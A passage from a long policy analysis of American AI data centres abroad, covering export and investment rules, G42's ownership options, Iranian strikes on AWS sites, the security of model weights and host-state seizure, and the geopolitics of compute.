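Since January 2025 the Treasury has also restricted some investments by Americans in Chinese AI, chip and quantum-computing companies. Under those first rules, an American investor must notify the Treasury of a stake in a Chinese developer whose model took more than 10²³ operations to train, and may not invest if the model took more than 10²⁵. Grok 4 took about 50 times that upper limit to train. Lower limits apply to models trained mainly on biological data.

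Congress has since put the programme into a statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The Treasury's proposal to carry it out, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), still separates deals that investors must report from deals they may not make. It would add prohibitions on AI and biotechnology, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). The public can comment until 7 December 2026.

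These rules would not have stopped Microsoft's purchase, because G42 is Emirati, and buying Chinese equipment does not make an Emirati company Chinese.

### If G42 became American

BIS has told G42 to become a "U.S. company" or reapply for its licence-free access to chips. Export-control lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause. G42's options include registering in an American state, selling a majority of its shares to Americans, or putting its most sensitive work under a separate American board. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Bloomberg later reported that G42 was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars. Its existing shareholders include Mubadala, Microsoft and the American private-equity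 firm Silver Lake, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات*.

Raising billions may not be enough to give G42 an American majority. Suppose the company were worth $20 billion and Americans already held 10 per cent. To reach half by buying new shares, they would have to invest $16 billion, which would give them $18 billion of a company worth $36 billion. Buying 40 per cent of the existing shares from the Emirati owners would cost only $8 billion, but the money would go to those owners, and G42 would have nothing extra to spend on chips.

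An investor can also own most of a company's shares without controlling it, because some shares carry extra votes. Cerebras, for example, has shares with 20 votes each. With similar shares, G42's Emirati owners could sell 60 per cent of the company and keep most of the votes. BIS might then accept G42 as a "U.S. company", while CFIUS would still treat it as foreign.

The reviews that followed would depend on how G42 made the change:

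| Event | Likely review |
|---|---|
| American funds buy shares in G42 | None by CFIUS, because the buyers are American |
| G42 moves its headquarters to the United States under Emirati control | CFIUS could examine later increases in the Emirati stake, and perhaps the move |
| Americans take control of G42 | Host governments, wherever G42 has subsidiaries in sensitive sectors |
| A G42 under American control buys a US chip company | None by CFIUS |
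| A US-registered G42 invests in a Chinese AI developer | The Treasury's outbound rules |

Just Security expects American ownership to give Washington greater oversight of G42, and it would do so for G42's operations and its dealings with China. But if Americans controlled G42, it could also buy a company like Cerebras with full voting rights and no CFIUS review. An American parent would also help G42 abroad by exempting it from the country-based licences for Indonesia, Malaysia and the other countries that BIS added in November.

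American ownership would hurt G42's business. The company sells "sovereign AI", meaning that customers in the Middle East and Africa can use its machines without giving a foreign power control over their data. American courts can order American companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise the core pitch". G42 says only that it already has substantial American ties and will comply with the rules.

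### Host states have their own reviews

A country that hosts a data centre can review its owners, regardless of the US government's view of them. The United Kingdom does this under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which has been in force since January 2022 and covers British as well as foreign buyers. A buyer must notify the government before its stake passes 25, 50 or 75 per cent of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, which include AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure. A deal that needs approval but is completed without it is legally void.

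British officials have 30 working days to clear a deal or call it in for a full assessment. The assessment can take another 30 working days, plus an extension of 45, which brings the total to as many as 105 working days, or about five months. Ministers can also call in deals that nobody had to notify, generally for up to five years after completion. In 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell most of a Welsh chip factory it had taken over the year before.

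The compulsory category for data centres largely covers companies that serve public bodies. A site that rents only to a private AI laboratory might fall outside it, and in 2025 the government consulted on redrawing the category. The power to call in deals is much broader. It covers land and equipment as well as companies, and a buyer can "control" an asset by gaining the right to use it. Ministers could therefore in principle examine a Chinese company's lease of a whole British data centre. In the United States, CFIUS's rules on corporate stakes would not easily cover such a lease.

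France requires investors from outside the European Union to get the economy ministry's approval before they take control of a French company in a sensitive field, or pass 25 per cent of its votes. The fields include AI research and the hosting of sensitive data. MGX has invested in a data centre near Paris whose main tenant is the French laboratory Mistral, and G42 has announced sites in France and Italy. French officials have more power over a later sale of such a campus than over its construction because France, like the United States, treats building a new site differently from buying a company.

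G42 has recently set up a company for Europe and the UK, and the British thresholds for national-security review count indirect ownership through a parent. Americans who bought control of G42 could therefore face questions from the British government, even though the chips, the buyers and most of the business were outside the UK.

### Too slow, or too lenient?

Most investors get an answer quickly. CFIUS cleared 67 per cent of the deals it considered in 2025 at the first stage, not counting the days when government shutdowns paused its deadlines. Those pauses totalled more than 120 days. Hard cases can take longer. Companies withdrew 61 of the 207 full notices they filed that year and refiled 51 of them, usually to gain time to negotiate conditions. For a start-up waiting to sell shares, as Cerebras was, a six-month delay can matter more than the conditions.

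The case that CFIUS has become too lenient relies on what happens after approval. CFIUS reached agreements on conditions in 7 per cent of notices in 2025, down from 23 per cent in 2022, according to National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*. Mondaq's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* adds that CFIUS disclosed no civil penalties. The fall in conditions is ambiguous evidence of leniency, because the administration set out to use fewer of them and some of the older ones may have been pointless. President Trump still blocked two deals, and companies abandoned seven others over security concerns.

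The drop in inspections is harder to defend. Officials made 40 site visits in 2025, down from 79 in 2024, while responsible for 234 agreements. At that rate, making one visit per agreement would take almost six years. A fast track for trusted investors makes sense only if someone checks that they deserve the trust, and the administration has been speeding up approvals while checking less.

Outsiders have almost no way to tell whether politics decides individual cases. The law forbids CFIUS to reveal even that a company has filed, and the public knows about the Cerebras review because Cerebras had to describe it to investors. This secrecy protects business plans, but it would also hide a favour to an Emirati fund whose government had promised $1.4 trillion. If CFIUS published short, anonymous summaries of its decisions, including how long each case took and what conditions it set, outsiders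 could see whether investors from favoured countries get easier terms for similar deals.

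## Attack, theft and seizure at foreign sites

Export licences control who receives the chips, and investment review controls who owns the companies. Neither protects a data centre from missiles, theft of its models, or seizure of its machines by the host government. The Week's *Data centers* quotes the writer Indranil Ghosh as saying that the security terms of the Gulf deals mostly dealt with keeping chips away from China, and that none allowed for a hostile neighbour firing missiles at the buildings. Iran attacked less than ten months after President Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus.

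### The strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, within days of the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

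AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", each with its own power, cooling and network, so that the others can take over if one fails. The zones are all within 100 kilometres of one another, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*. A signal crosses that distance in about half a millisecond, so a bank can save a payment in two zones almost at once.

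This arrangement works when zones fail independently, as they usually do in a fire or a power cut. Drones that can reach one zone can also reach its neighbours, and in the UAE they disabled two of the three zones on the same day. Three large Emirati banks, the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem and several payment companies reported disruption. AWS has guards, fences and cameras, but they are meant to stop intruders rather than drones.

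| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | UAE | Direct hits on two sites; two of three zones offline |
| 1 March | Bahrain | Drone lands near a site; one zone offline |
| 23 March | Bahrain | Drone activity disrupts the region again |
| April | Bahrain | A second zone fails; the whole region goes offline |
| 21 July | Bahrain | Iran says it has destroyed the site with cruise missiles |
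| 15 September | Both | AWS says some customers' data is beyond recovery |

After the second disruption in Bahrain, AWS again advised customers to move their work elsewhere, according to *AWS Bahrain operations disrupted for second time this month* (The National, 2026). Most had done so before the region failed in April. Customers who had not moved lost everything they kept only in Bahrain, and customers in the UAE lost what they kept only in one of the three zones there, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026).

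AWS made that announcement 198 days after the first strikes, when it was still working on the other two UAE zones. It said in the update that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (Reuters, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). AWS is replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised news about Bahrain in early 2027.

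A copy in another country would have saved the data, and The Week calls duplication the cheapest protection. But some customers choose a local data centre so that their records stay in the country. They have to either let a copy leave the country or accept the risk of losing their data.

An AI laboratory would have less trouble protecting its data than its chips. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 4 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit link can send out of the country in about five minutes, and developers save copies throughout a training run. Replacing 100,000 Blackwell chips would cost about $4.2 billion, and the owner would have to wait for delivery along with NVIDIA's other customers.

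### Why Iran chose data centres

Iran said the July strike was retaliation for an American attack on its unfinished Darkhovin nuclear plant, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026). Bahrain had not responded to the claim at the time. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* that satellite images showed extensive damage to the site. Goldman dates the first attack there to 30 April, but AWS had reported damage in Bahrain at the start of March. The region was already offline, so the July strike probably interrupted no working service, but it may have destroyed equipment that AWS still hoped to recover.

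Iran said it chose Amazon because the company sells cloud services to the American military. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth $9 billion. An Air Force contractor told reporters that the military keeps its classified work in facilities inside the United States, although some contractors' data may have been at the damaged sites. Outsiders cannot check, because one building can hold both military and commercial records.

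Iran could use the same argument against Stargate UAE, since Oracle is due to help operate it. Early in the war Iran published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA sites. In April its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed the location to Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

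The United States has also struck a data centre in Iran. By August the two sides had attacked at least five between them, which makes it harder for Washington to argue that such buildings are off limits.

### Splitting up the campus

Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans for the Abu Dhabi campus because of the threat, and four said it would probably build a network of sites across the country. Builders are expected to finish the first phase at the current site, with some added protection, and build the rest elsewhere. Officials are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, extra power and cooling, and air defences that include interceptors and jamming equipment. They may store the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and north-east.

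Stan (2026) remarks in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that these measures are more typical of military engineering than of the data-centre industry. G42 says only that work is going to plan and that it keeps the details under review. Reuters could not establish whether officials had settled on a new plan, or how it would affect cost and schedule.

Several smaller sites need more equipment than one large site. Suppose the remaining 4 gigawatts go to eight sites of 500 megawatts, cooling plants come in 50-megawatt units, and every site keeps two spare units. A single campus would need 82 units and the eight sites 96, or 17 per cent more. The same applies to backup generators and substations. Each site also needs its own air defences, whereas one set could cover a single campus.

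A data centre with buried halls still needs equipment on the surface. Nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat, so a 500-megawatt site has to release about 500 megawatts of heat through machinery that reaches the open air. Power lines also have to come in.

If all this raised the cost of buildings, cooling and electrical equipment by 20 per cent, it would add $2.8 billion per gigawatt at Epoch AI's American prices. That is about 7 per cent of the full cost of a site, most of which goes on servers. For 4 gigawatts, the increase would be about $11 billion. Abu Dhabi could afford that, but a private developer might not be able to.

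Splitting a data centre across several sites would disrupt training less than construction. In Epoch AI's example of 23 linked American sites, dedicated fibre kept the delay to 5 per cent at most. Sites in the UAE would be a few hundred kilometres apart, so a signal would take two or three milliseconds to travel between them. The developer would have to lay and protect the fibre. Under conventional methods, a training run would stop if one site went down. Newer methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let the remaining sites carry on, but nobody has shown that they work for a frontier model.

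Dispersal might even make power easier to find, because smaller sites could go wherever the grid has spare capacity.

### Insurance

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so the owner of a Gulf data centre has to buy separate cover. Goldman reports that the cost of insuring data centres is rising steeply and some insurers refuse to cover certain risks. An executive at the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that data centres are in effect giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and owners can do little to harden them against bombs and drones.

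No public source gives the insurance premiums for Gulf sites, but their effect can be roughly estimated. A typical gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and equip, so each percentage point of that value charged as a yearly premium would add $380 million, or more than 4 per cent, to a yearly bill of $8.5 billion. A 5 per cent premium would cost more than twice as much as the site's $0.9 billion in running costs, which include electricity.

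Lenders normally insist on insurance, so a site without it may not get a loan. This matters more to Humain, which hopes to borrow against its customers' contracts, than to G42, which can build with state money. The Emirati government in effect already insures Stargate UAE, because it would bear most of any loss.

### Stolen model weights

A model's weights, or parameters, store what it learned in training, and anyone who has the weights file and suitable software and chips can run the model. At $3 per chip-hour, a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $280 million on Blackwell chips and more on older H100s. At the same price, four eight-chip Blackwell servers, which have enough memory to run a model with 2 trillion parameters, would rent for about $2,300 a day.

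Someone who steals a model's weights does not need to repeat the training or pay for the failed experiments that came before it. The developer cannot cut off the thief's access the way it can a customer's, and the thief can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards.

A stolen model does not come with the training data, the developer's software or its staff's knowledge, so the thief would still struggle to build the next one. It also loses value as better models appear. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six months in cybersecurity, so stealing a closed model would give a lead of perhaps that long over someone who waited for an open-weight equivalent.

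A laboratory has to put a full copy of a model's weights in any building that runs the model. If OpenAI serves users from Abu Dhabi, its models will be on machines in G42's halls there. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for protecting weights, each defined by the attacker it should withstand.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop |
|---|---|
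| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups, and insiders |
| 4 | Leading states' intelligence services, in routine operations |
| 5 | The same services, when the model is a top priority |

The lower levels mostly require ordinary good security. At the higher levels, the laboratory has to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, keep them encrypted even while chips are using them, and pay outsiders to test its defences. RAND's researchers thought that companies would need government help to reach the top level.

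A foreign site makes levels 4 and 5 harder to reach, because the laboratory depends on a landlord, guards and police who answer to another state. An American laboratory could ask the US government to help guard a building in Texas, but the same help in Abu Dhabi would require the consent of the Emirati government, which might be one of the parties the laboratory wanted to keep out.

### The rescinded control on weights

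For a time, American law required licences for some model weights, as it does for some chips. In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". According to the law firm King & Spalding, it covered only closed models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, about a fifth of Grok 4's total. Open-weight models were exempt, since licensing does little to restrict files that anyone can download.

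The control could also apply to weights that a developer produced abroad using chips made with American technology. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, BIS also warned cloud companies in the United States to watch for diversion when they trained an advanced model for a foreign company's American subsidiary and then handed over the weights.

BIS never enforced its licence requirement for frontier model weights and dropped it in November 2026 with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal affected lawful transfers, such as an American laboratory selling a copy of its best model to a foreign company to run on its own machines, but not theft, since thieves would not have applied for a licence. Under the requirement, BIS could have refused such a sale or made the buyer meet a security standard first. It can still block transfers to companies on the Entity List and other dangerous users.

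The old control had defects. A fixed count of training operations becomes a less reliable measure of what a model can do each year, because better methods get more out of the same computing. The rule also had licence exceptions for trusted recipients, so OpenAI could probably have put its models in Abu Dhabi without applying for a licence.

Laboratories now decide how well to protect model weights abroad. They have a strong reason to protect them well, since they would lose a product worth billions if the weights were stolen. But a stolen model could also help a hostile government attack other countries' computers, and the laboratory would not bear that damage. BIS could have addressed this risk by making good weight security a condition of chip licences for any site that receives large numbers of accelerators, but the July 2026 UAE rule does not include this condition.

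### If the host kept the machines

Suppose OpenAI and Oracle are operating the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, with about 100,000 Blackwell chips. The United States and the UAE then fall out. The American staff go home, NVIDIA stops sending parts and software, and the UAE takes over the site.

The UAE would gain nothing by seizing the buildings, because G42's subsidiary Khazna already owns them. Without chips they are only well-connected warehouses.

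If the UAE seized the chips, they would keep working. As far as anyone outside NVIDIA knows, nobody can switch them off remotely, and G42's monitoring system would only let Washington watch them. The chips would gradually fail, and the UAE would have no legal source of spares, though engineers could stretch the supply by taking parts from broken racks. If 5 per cent failed each year, 86 per cent would still work after three years. If 10 per cent failed each year, 73 per cent would.

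The software already on the machines would also keep running, but without fixes for faults and security holes. New models often need newer versions of it, so the cluster would become harder to use over a year or two. If OpenAI's staff had time to delete its models, or had kept them encrypted, the UAE would get only the machines. In a sudden takeover, the UAE might also steal the model weights.

The missing staff would cause the first problems, because their replacements would have to learn how the cluster's network, cooling and job scheduling fit together. G42's Core42 division already runs chips and sells computing, so it would probably need weeks or months to do this, while a host state with no such company might need far longer.

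| What the host has | What it could run | How long that would last |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Nothing, until it found other chips | – |
| Buildings and chips | Little, until engineers could restart the cluster | Chips: several years, in falling numbers |
| The same, plus installed software and capable local staff | Open-weight models for the whole country, and large training runs | One to three years before old software and failures hurt badly |
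| The same, plus updates and the original staff | Everything the site could do before | Until the chips were out of date |

The times are rough estimates, but even in the third row, a host with 100,000 Blackwell chips and good engineers could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 39 days. That would have been a frontier run in 2025, but it would be much smaller by later standards, since the computing power of the largest single site has been doubling every seven months. If that continued, the largest site in November 2028 would have about 70 times the computing power of the seized cluster.

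After a break with the United States, the UAE could also rent the cluster to Chinese companies. The National Law Review explains that under the November 2026 remote-access rule, chips already installed abroad can need new American authorisation when their use changes. But BIS's main penalty is to withhold future chips, which the UAE would no longer be receiving.

A takeover would give the UAE about $4.2 billion of chips, some or all of which G42 may already own. It would also put at risk every later shipment, the UAE's investments in the United States and its military ties with Washington during a war. A takeover would make sense only if relations between the two countries had already collapsed for other reasons.

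A host state is more likely to apply pressure than to seize a site. It can delay permits, ration electricity in a shortage, ask that its ministries get computing time before foreign customers, or demand data under its own laws. It can also decide who may connect to the site from abroad. In November the UAE government's head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said that data centres "have to be secured as sovereign assets", and that protection has to reach every vendor with remote access to their systems (Khaleej Times, *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026). He was talking about defence against attackers, but a government that controls these connections could also close them in a dispute, cutting off suppliers' software updates and the monitoring that Washington would carry out through them.

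### Theft and sabotage in the United States

Data centres in the United States also face theft and sabotage. A server's location may not matter to someone stealing weights over a network, and an employee in Virginia can take bribes as easily as one in Abu Dhabi. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of an extraction that used Claude's answers and needed no access to a data centre. American officials' suspicions about Megaspeed's former executive concerned her closeness to the head of a Californian company.

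The risk of theft depends more on the operator's security than on the site's location. Location matters mainly at the two highest levels, where a laboratory has to rely on the local state for protection or defend itself against that state.

The risk of missile attack depends almost entirely on location, so foreign sites vary too much to be treated as one category. Iran can hit Abu Dhabi and Bahrain, and it has said why it wants to. A site in Johor or Frankfurt has no neighbour firing at American companies, but a data centre in South Korea is within range of a hostile army. Governments could ask about air defence and insurance when they review a project, as they now ask about ownership.

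Any state can seize a data centre on its own territory, and the American government has emergency powers over industry at home. A laboratory might fear seizure by either the host government or the American one, but for Washington, only a foreign seizure puts the chips beyond the reach of American courts and police.

Foreign sites can also make the whole system safer. AWS's customers recovered by moving their work to other regions, and a company with data centres on several continents is harder to disable than one with a single huge campus in Texas. But the sites have to be far enough apart. AWS's regions in the UAE and Bahrain could not back each other up because Iran damaged both on the same day.

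## Who gains power when computing capacity is built abroad

Each data centre built abroad puts chips on land that another government controls. Just Security argues that the Trump administration gave away "control over compute", which may prove to be one of the most valuable US geopolitical assets, in its July 2026 UAE rule. Whether that is right depends on what counts as a geopolitical asset and who holds control over compute.

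### Compute as a geopolitical asset

A geopolitical asset is something scarce that other countries need and that its holder can withhold. Seawater does not qualify because it is not scarce, and a rare painting does not because no country needs it. A published scientific discovery may be rare and useful, but the country that made it can no longer withhold it.

Advanced chips are scarce, and one company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI (2026). But a fixed stock of chips quickly becomes a smaller share of the world's AI compute, which has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and now totals 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to the same survey. A country with 1 million H100-equivalents would hold about 6 per cent. If it bought nothing more and growth continued at the same rate, its share would fall to 1.8 per cent after a year and 0.5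 per cent after two.

How much a country needs foreign providers is harder to judge. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that countries cannot stockpile AI capabilities, so one that relies on foreign providers could lose access in the middle of a crisis. That is true of a country that rents computing capacity, but one that owns chips and has downloaded an open-weight model has a limited stockpile, which lasts until the chips fail or the model falls too far behind newer ones.

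Several parties can withhold compute. The host state can cut the electricity and the tenant can leave, as at Stargate UAE, but the supplier state has the most power over time because its customers must keep buying new chips.

### The comparison with oil

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a country that hosts a large part of the world's AI infrastructure to a member of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. They think even a single-digit percentage of world supply would be enough to hurt others, if the host could credibly take it offline. The Middle East Institute thinks the Gulf states could account for 5 to 10 per cent of new AI chip deployments, which would put them in that range.

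Comparing computing capacity to oil overstates the host's power. An oil producer that cuts output can sell the same oil later, but an unused hour of computing is lost. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity. A host that shut down a gigawatt would therefore cost itself or its tenants about $2 billion a month. The chips would also lose value during the shutdown, since operators replace them every three to six years.

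An oil producer with its own fields and engineers can keep pumping during a dispute with its customers, but a data centre needs parts, software and new chips from abroad. Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* reports that Winter-Levy expects the Gulf states to depend on foreign chips for the foreseeable future.

A host's threat to close a site works best against a tenant that cannot move. Most of Amazon's customers in Bahrain moved their work to other regions within weeks. A laboratory halfway through a long training run might find no spare cluster of the same size anywhere, so it would be more vulnerable to the threat than a cloud customer such as a bank.

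### Where the world's compute is

In the newest estimate of national shares, dated 27 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to find that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States. About 10 per cent ended up in China, including the chips that China makes itself, and about 18 per cent in all other countries combined.

| Estimate | United States | China | Everyone else |
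|---|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered since 2022 (October 2026) | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Known clusters (May 2025) | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |

The older figures, also from Epoch AI, cover large clusters that researchers could identify, so the difference between the two rows does not prove that China has lost ground. Customs records also miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's compute. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, or 12 per cent of Stanford HAI's world figure, close to the customs-based share.

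Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of their chips are in Malaysia, Indonesia and the Gulf, where the host state controls the building but the owner is still subject to American law.

Countries outside the United States, China and Europe will probably gain a larger share of the world's compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that they will have around 11 per cent by the end of the decade. It puts announced gigawatt-scale projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil at almost 24 gigawatts. Announcements are a weak guide to what will be built, as Stargate UAE's missing lease suggests, and the forecast allows for more failures in these countries than in the United States or Europe.

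### Is it quicker to build abroad?

The case for building abroad starts from rivalry with China. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argues that the country with the most compute will lead in AI, and that the United States must add capacity overseas to outscale China. Supporters add that data centres in the United States wait too long for power and permits, and that foreign partners bring money and energy. They also argue that China will supply anyone the United States refuses, and that host countries which depend on American chips will stay aligned with the United States.

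The claim about delay is weaker than it sounds. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a 100-megawatt AI data centre takes from project approval to first operation:

| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, before the war | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

"Approval" here means the developer already has its main permits and a plan for power. The figures leave out the site search and early permits, where a state-backed Emirati developer may save the most time. They also assume a friendly jurisdiction within each country, such as Texas, where OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts of its site running in 13 months.

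A two-month lead isn't worth much. In the Carnegie model, a three-month delay costs an American site $178 million over its life, out of a total value of roughly $10 billion, so a two-month delay would cost a little over 1 per cent. The Emirati figure is also uncertain, because nobody had built a site of 100 megawatts or more in the UAE when GovAI, a British research centre, compared the two countries in *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* GovAI found that total costs were similar and suggested that American companies were going there for other reasons, such as subsidies or a hedge against delays at home. Stargate UAE's first phase was still under construction 18 months after the two presidents unveiled the campus, which is roughly in line with the estimate.

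Delay is the greater risk. In the Carnegie model, a one-year slowdown in American projects would drop the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Such a delay could happen, because new power plants took an average of five years to connect to the American grid in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s, and legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centres. Developers have avoided the wait for a grid connection by installing gas turbines on site, but large turbines are in short supply, and the method gets harder to use at sites of several gigawatts.

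The Gulf could supply only part of the electricity that AI data centres need. They will probably need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, or about 880 terawatt-hours a year at full load. The six Gulf monarchies together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023 for all uses. Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore favour a wider group of democracies, including Canada for its hydroelectric power, the Nordic countries for their cool climate and Australia for its sun.

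### What partners bring

MGX's AI fund, the first for which Abu Dhabi turned to outside investors, is already investing in OpenAI, xAI, chips and data centres, according to Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. Much of that spending supports American companies. Core42 also plans to more than triple its computing capacity in Buffalo, New York, to 60 megawatts, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi doubles down on French AI with fresh deals*. Abu Dhabi can therefore finance American computing without any chips leaving the United States, so its money is not a reason to build the data centres in the Gulf.

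The evidence on whether energy is cheaper abroad is mixed. AGSI reports a Saudi industrial tariff of 5.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, against an American industrial average of about 9 cents. At those prices, a one-gigawatt data centre running all year in Saudi Arabia would save about $320 million, or 4 per cent of its $8.5 billion total yearly cost. GovAI compared the United States with the UAE and found American energy cheaper. The two findings cover different host countries, and a large American data centre can often get power for less than the industrial average.

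Saudi Arabia could also burn its own crude, which costs less than $10 a barrel to produce, according to Middle East Eye. But it would give up the export price of every barrel it burned.

### Would Huawei step in?

American officials fear that Chinese companies will come to dominate data centres abroad as they did telecoms networks. Huawei is the most likely supplier, but it can't make enough chips. Epoch AI (2026) expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, with the processing power of 880,000 H100s. NVIDIA is expected to produce 5.9 million, with the power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total processing power would be less than 4 per cent of NVIDIA's. The Council on Foreign Relations reached the same figure for 2026 by assuming that Huawei would make 2 million chips, and projected a fall to 2 per cent in 2027.

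Memory is the main bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory, and China's own factories make too little to replace it. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, Epoch AI thinks its output could stay at around 1 per cent of NVIDIA's through 2028. Huawei's chips are also weaker. The Ascend 950 has about half the processing power of the H100, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2022.

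Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said much the same in September when he told reporters "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei sells small volumes to a few countries where demand is strong, but has no plan for a full international launch. It had also raised the price of one Ascend model by 60 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*.

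Huawei can win politically important contracts even if it exports few chips. In September, people familiar with the matter said that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a government-run cloud with a budget of 2 billion ringgit, about $490 million (The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*). Malaysia would be the first government outside China known to have chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones. Huawei was also bidding for an Egyptian government data centre, and the Trump administration was preparing a rival offer.

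The Malaysian order would provide very little computing capacity. Even if the government spent the whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a newer Huawei model, it would get about 25,000. Those chips would have less than 4 per cent of the capacity projected for the DayOne site at Nusajaya, also in Malaysia.

In November Washington offered $50 million towards the same project, with possible roles for American companies, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*. Malaysia keeps control of the design and purchasing, so it has not necessarily turned Huawei down. The warning about Chinese suppliers therefore has some force for small, prestigious government projects, but very little for a gigawatt campus. Nobody could fill one with Huawei chips this year, because 500,000 Blackwells have far more processing power than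 Huawei's whole annual output.

### Does dependence buy loyalty?

Malaysia's response to the November rules supports the claim that American chips tie a host country to Washington. Its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply", and the government promised to tell data centres not to serve the blacklisted companies (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). Analysts expect the industry to shift further towards American customers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). They count 12.3 gigawatts of planned capacity in Malaysia with electricity already secured.

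Malaysia has less to lose than this compliance suggests. In the worst case considered by the Malaysian bank CIMB, a six-month disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of construction would take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027, in an economy that grew 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. A government might accept that loss for the sake of something it cared about more.

Dependence also gives hosts a reason to look for alternatives. Campus AI, MGX's data-centre venture with Mistral in France, also includes NVIDIA and the state investment bank Bpifrance. In June the partners said they would choose a second site and aim for up to 3 gigawatts across France (WAM's *MGX, strategic partners to expand Campus AI in France with second site* (2026)). Semafor puts the total investment at €7.5 billion, or $8.7 billion, which would build and equip about 230 megawatts at Epoch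 AI's American prices. The partners have not announced funding for the other 2.8 gigawatts.

Just Security sees the French investment as a sign that Abu Dhabi wants options outside the American and Chinese systems. The investment gives Abu Dhabi access to a European laboratory's models and a site under French law. But it provides only limited independence, because NVIDIA is one of the partners and Washington could still restrict the chips. Abu Dhabi is closely tied to Washington for hardware, but much less so for models, cloud services and money.

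### The case against

Opponents of building abroad first object that every chip sent to the Gulf is unavailable at home. Soliman estimates that each gigawatt requires roughly 500,000 chips, so the full Abu Dhabi campus would need 2.5 million, or about 42 per cent of NVIDIA's output this year. However, the campus would fill over several years. The reported Emirati allowance of 500,000 chips a year is about 8 per cent of current output, and most of those chips would go to American companies.

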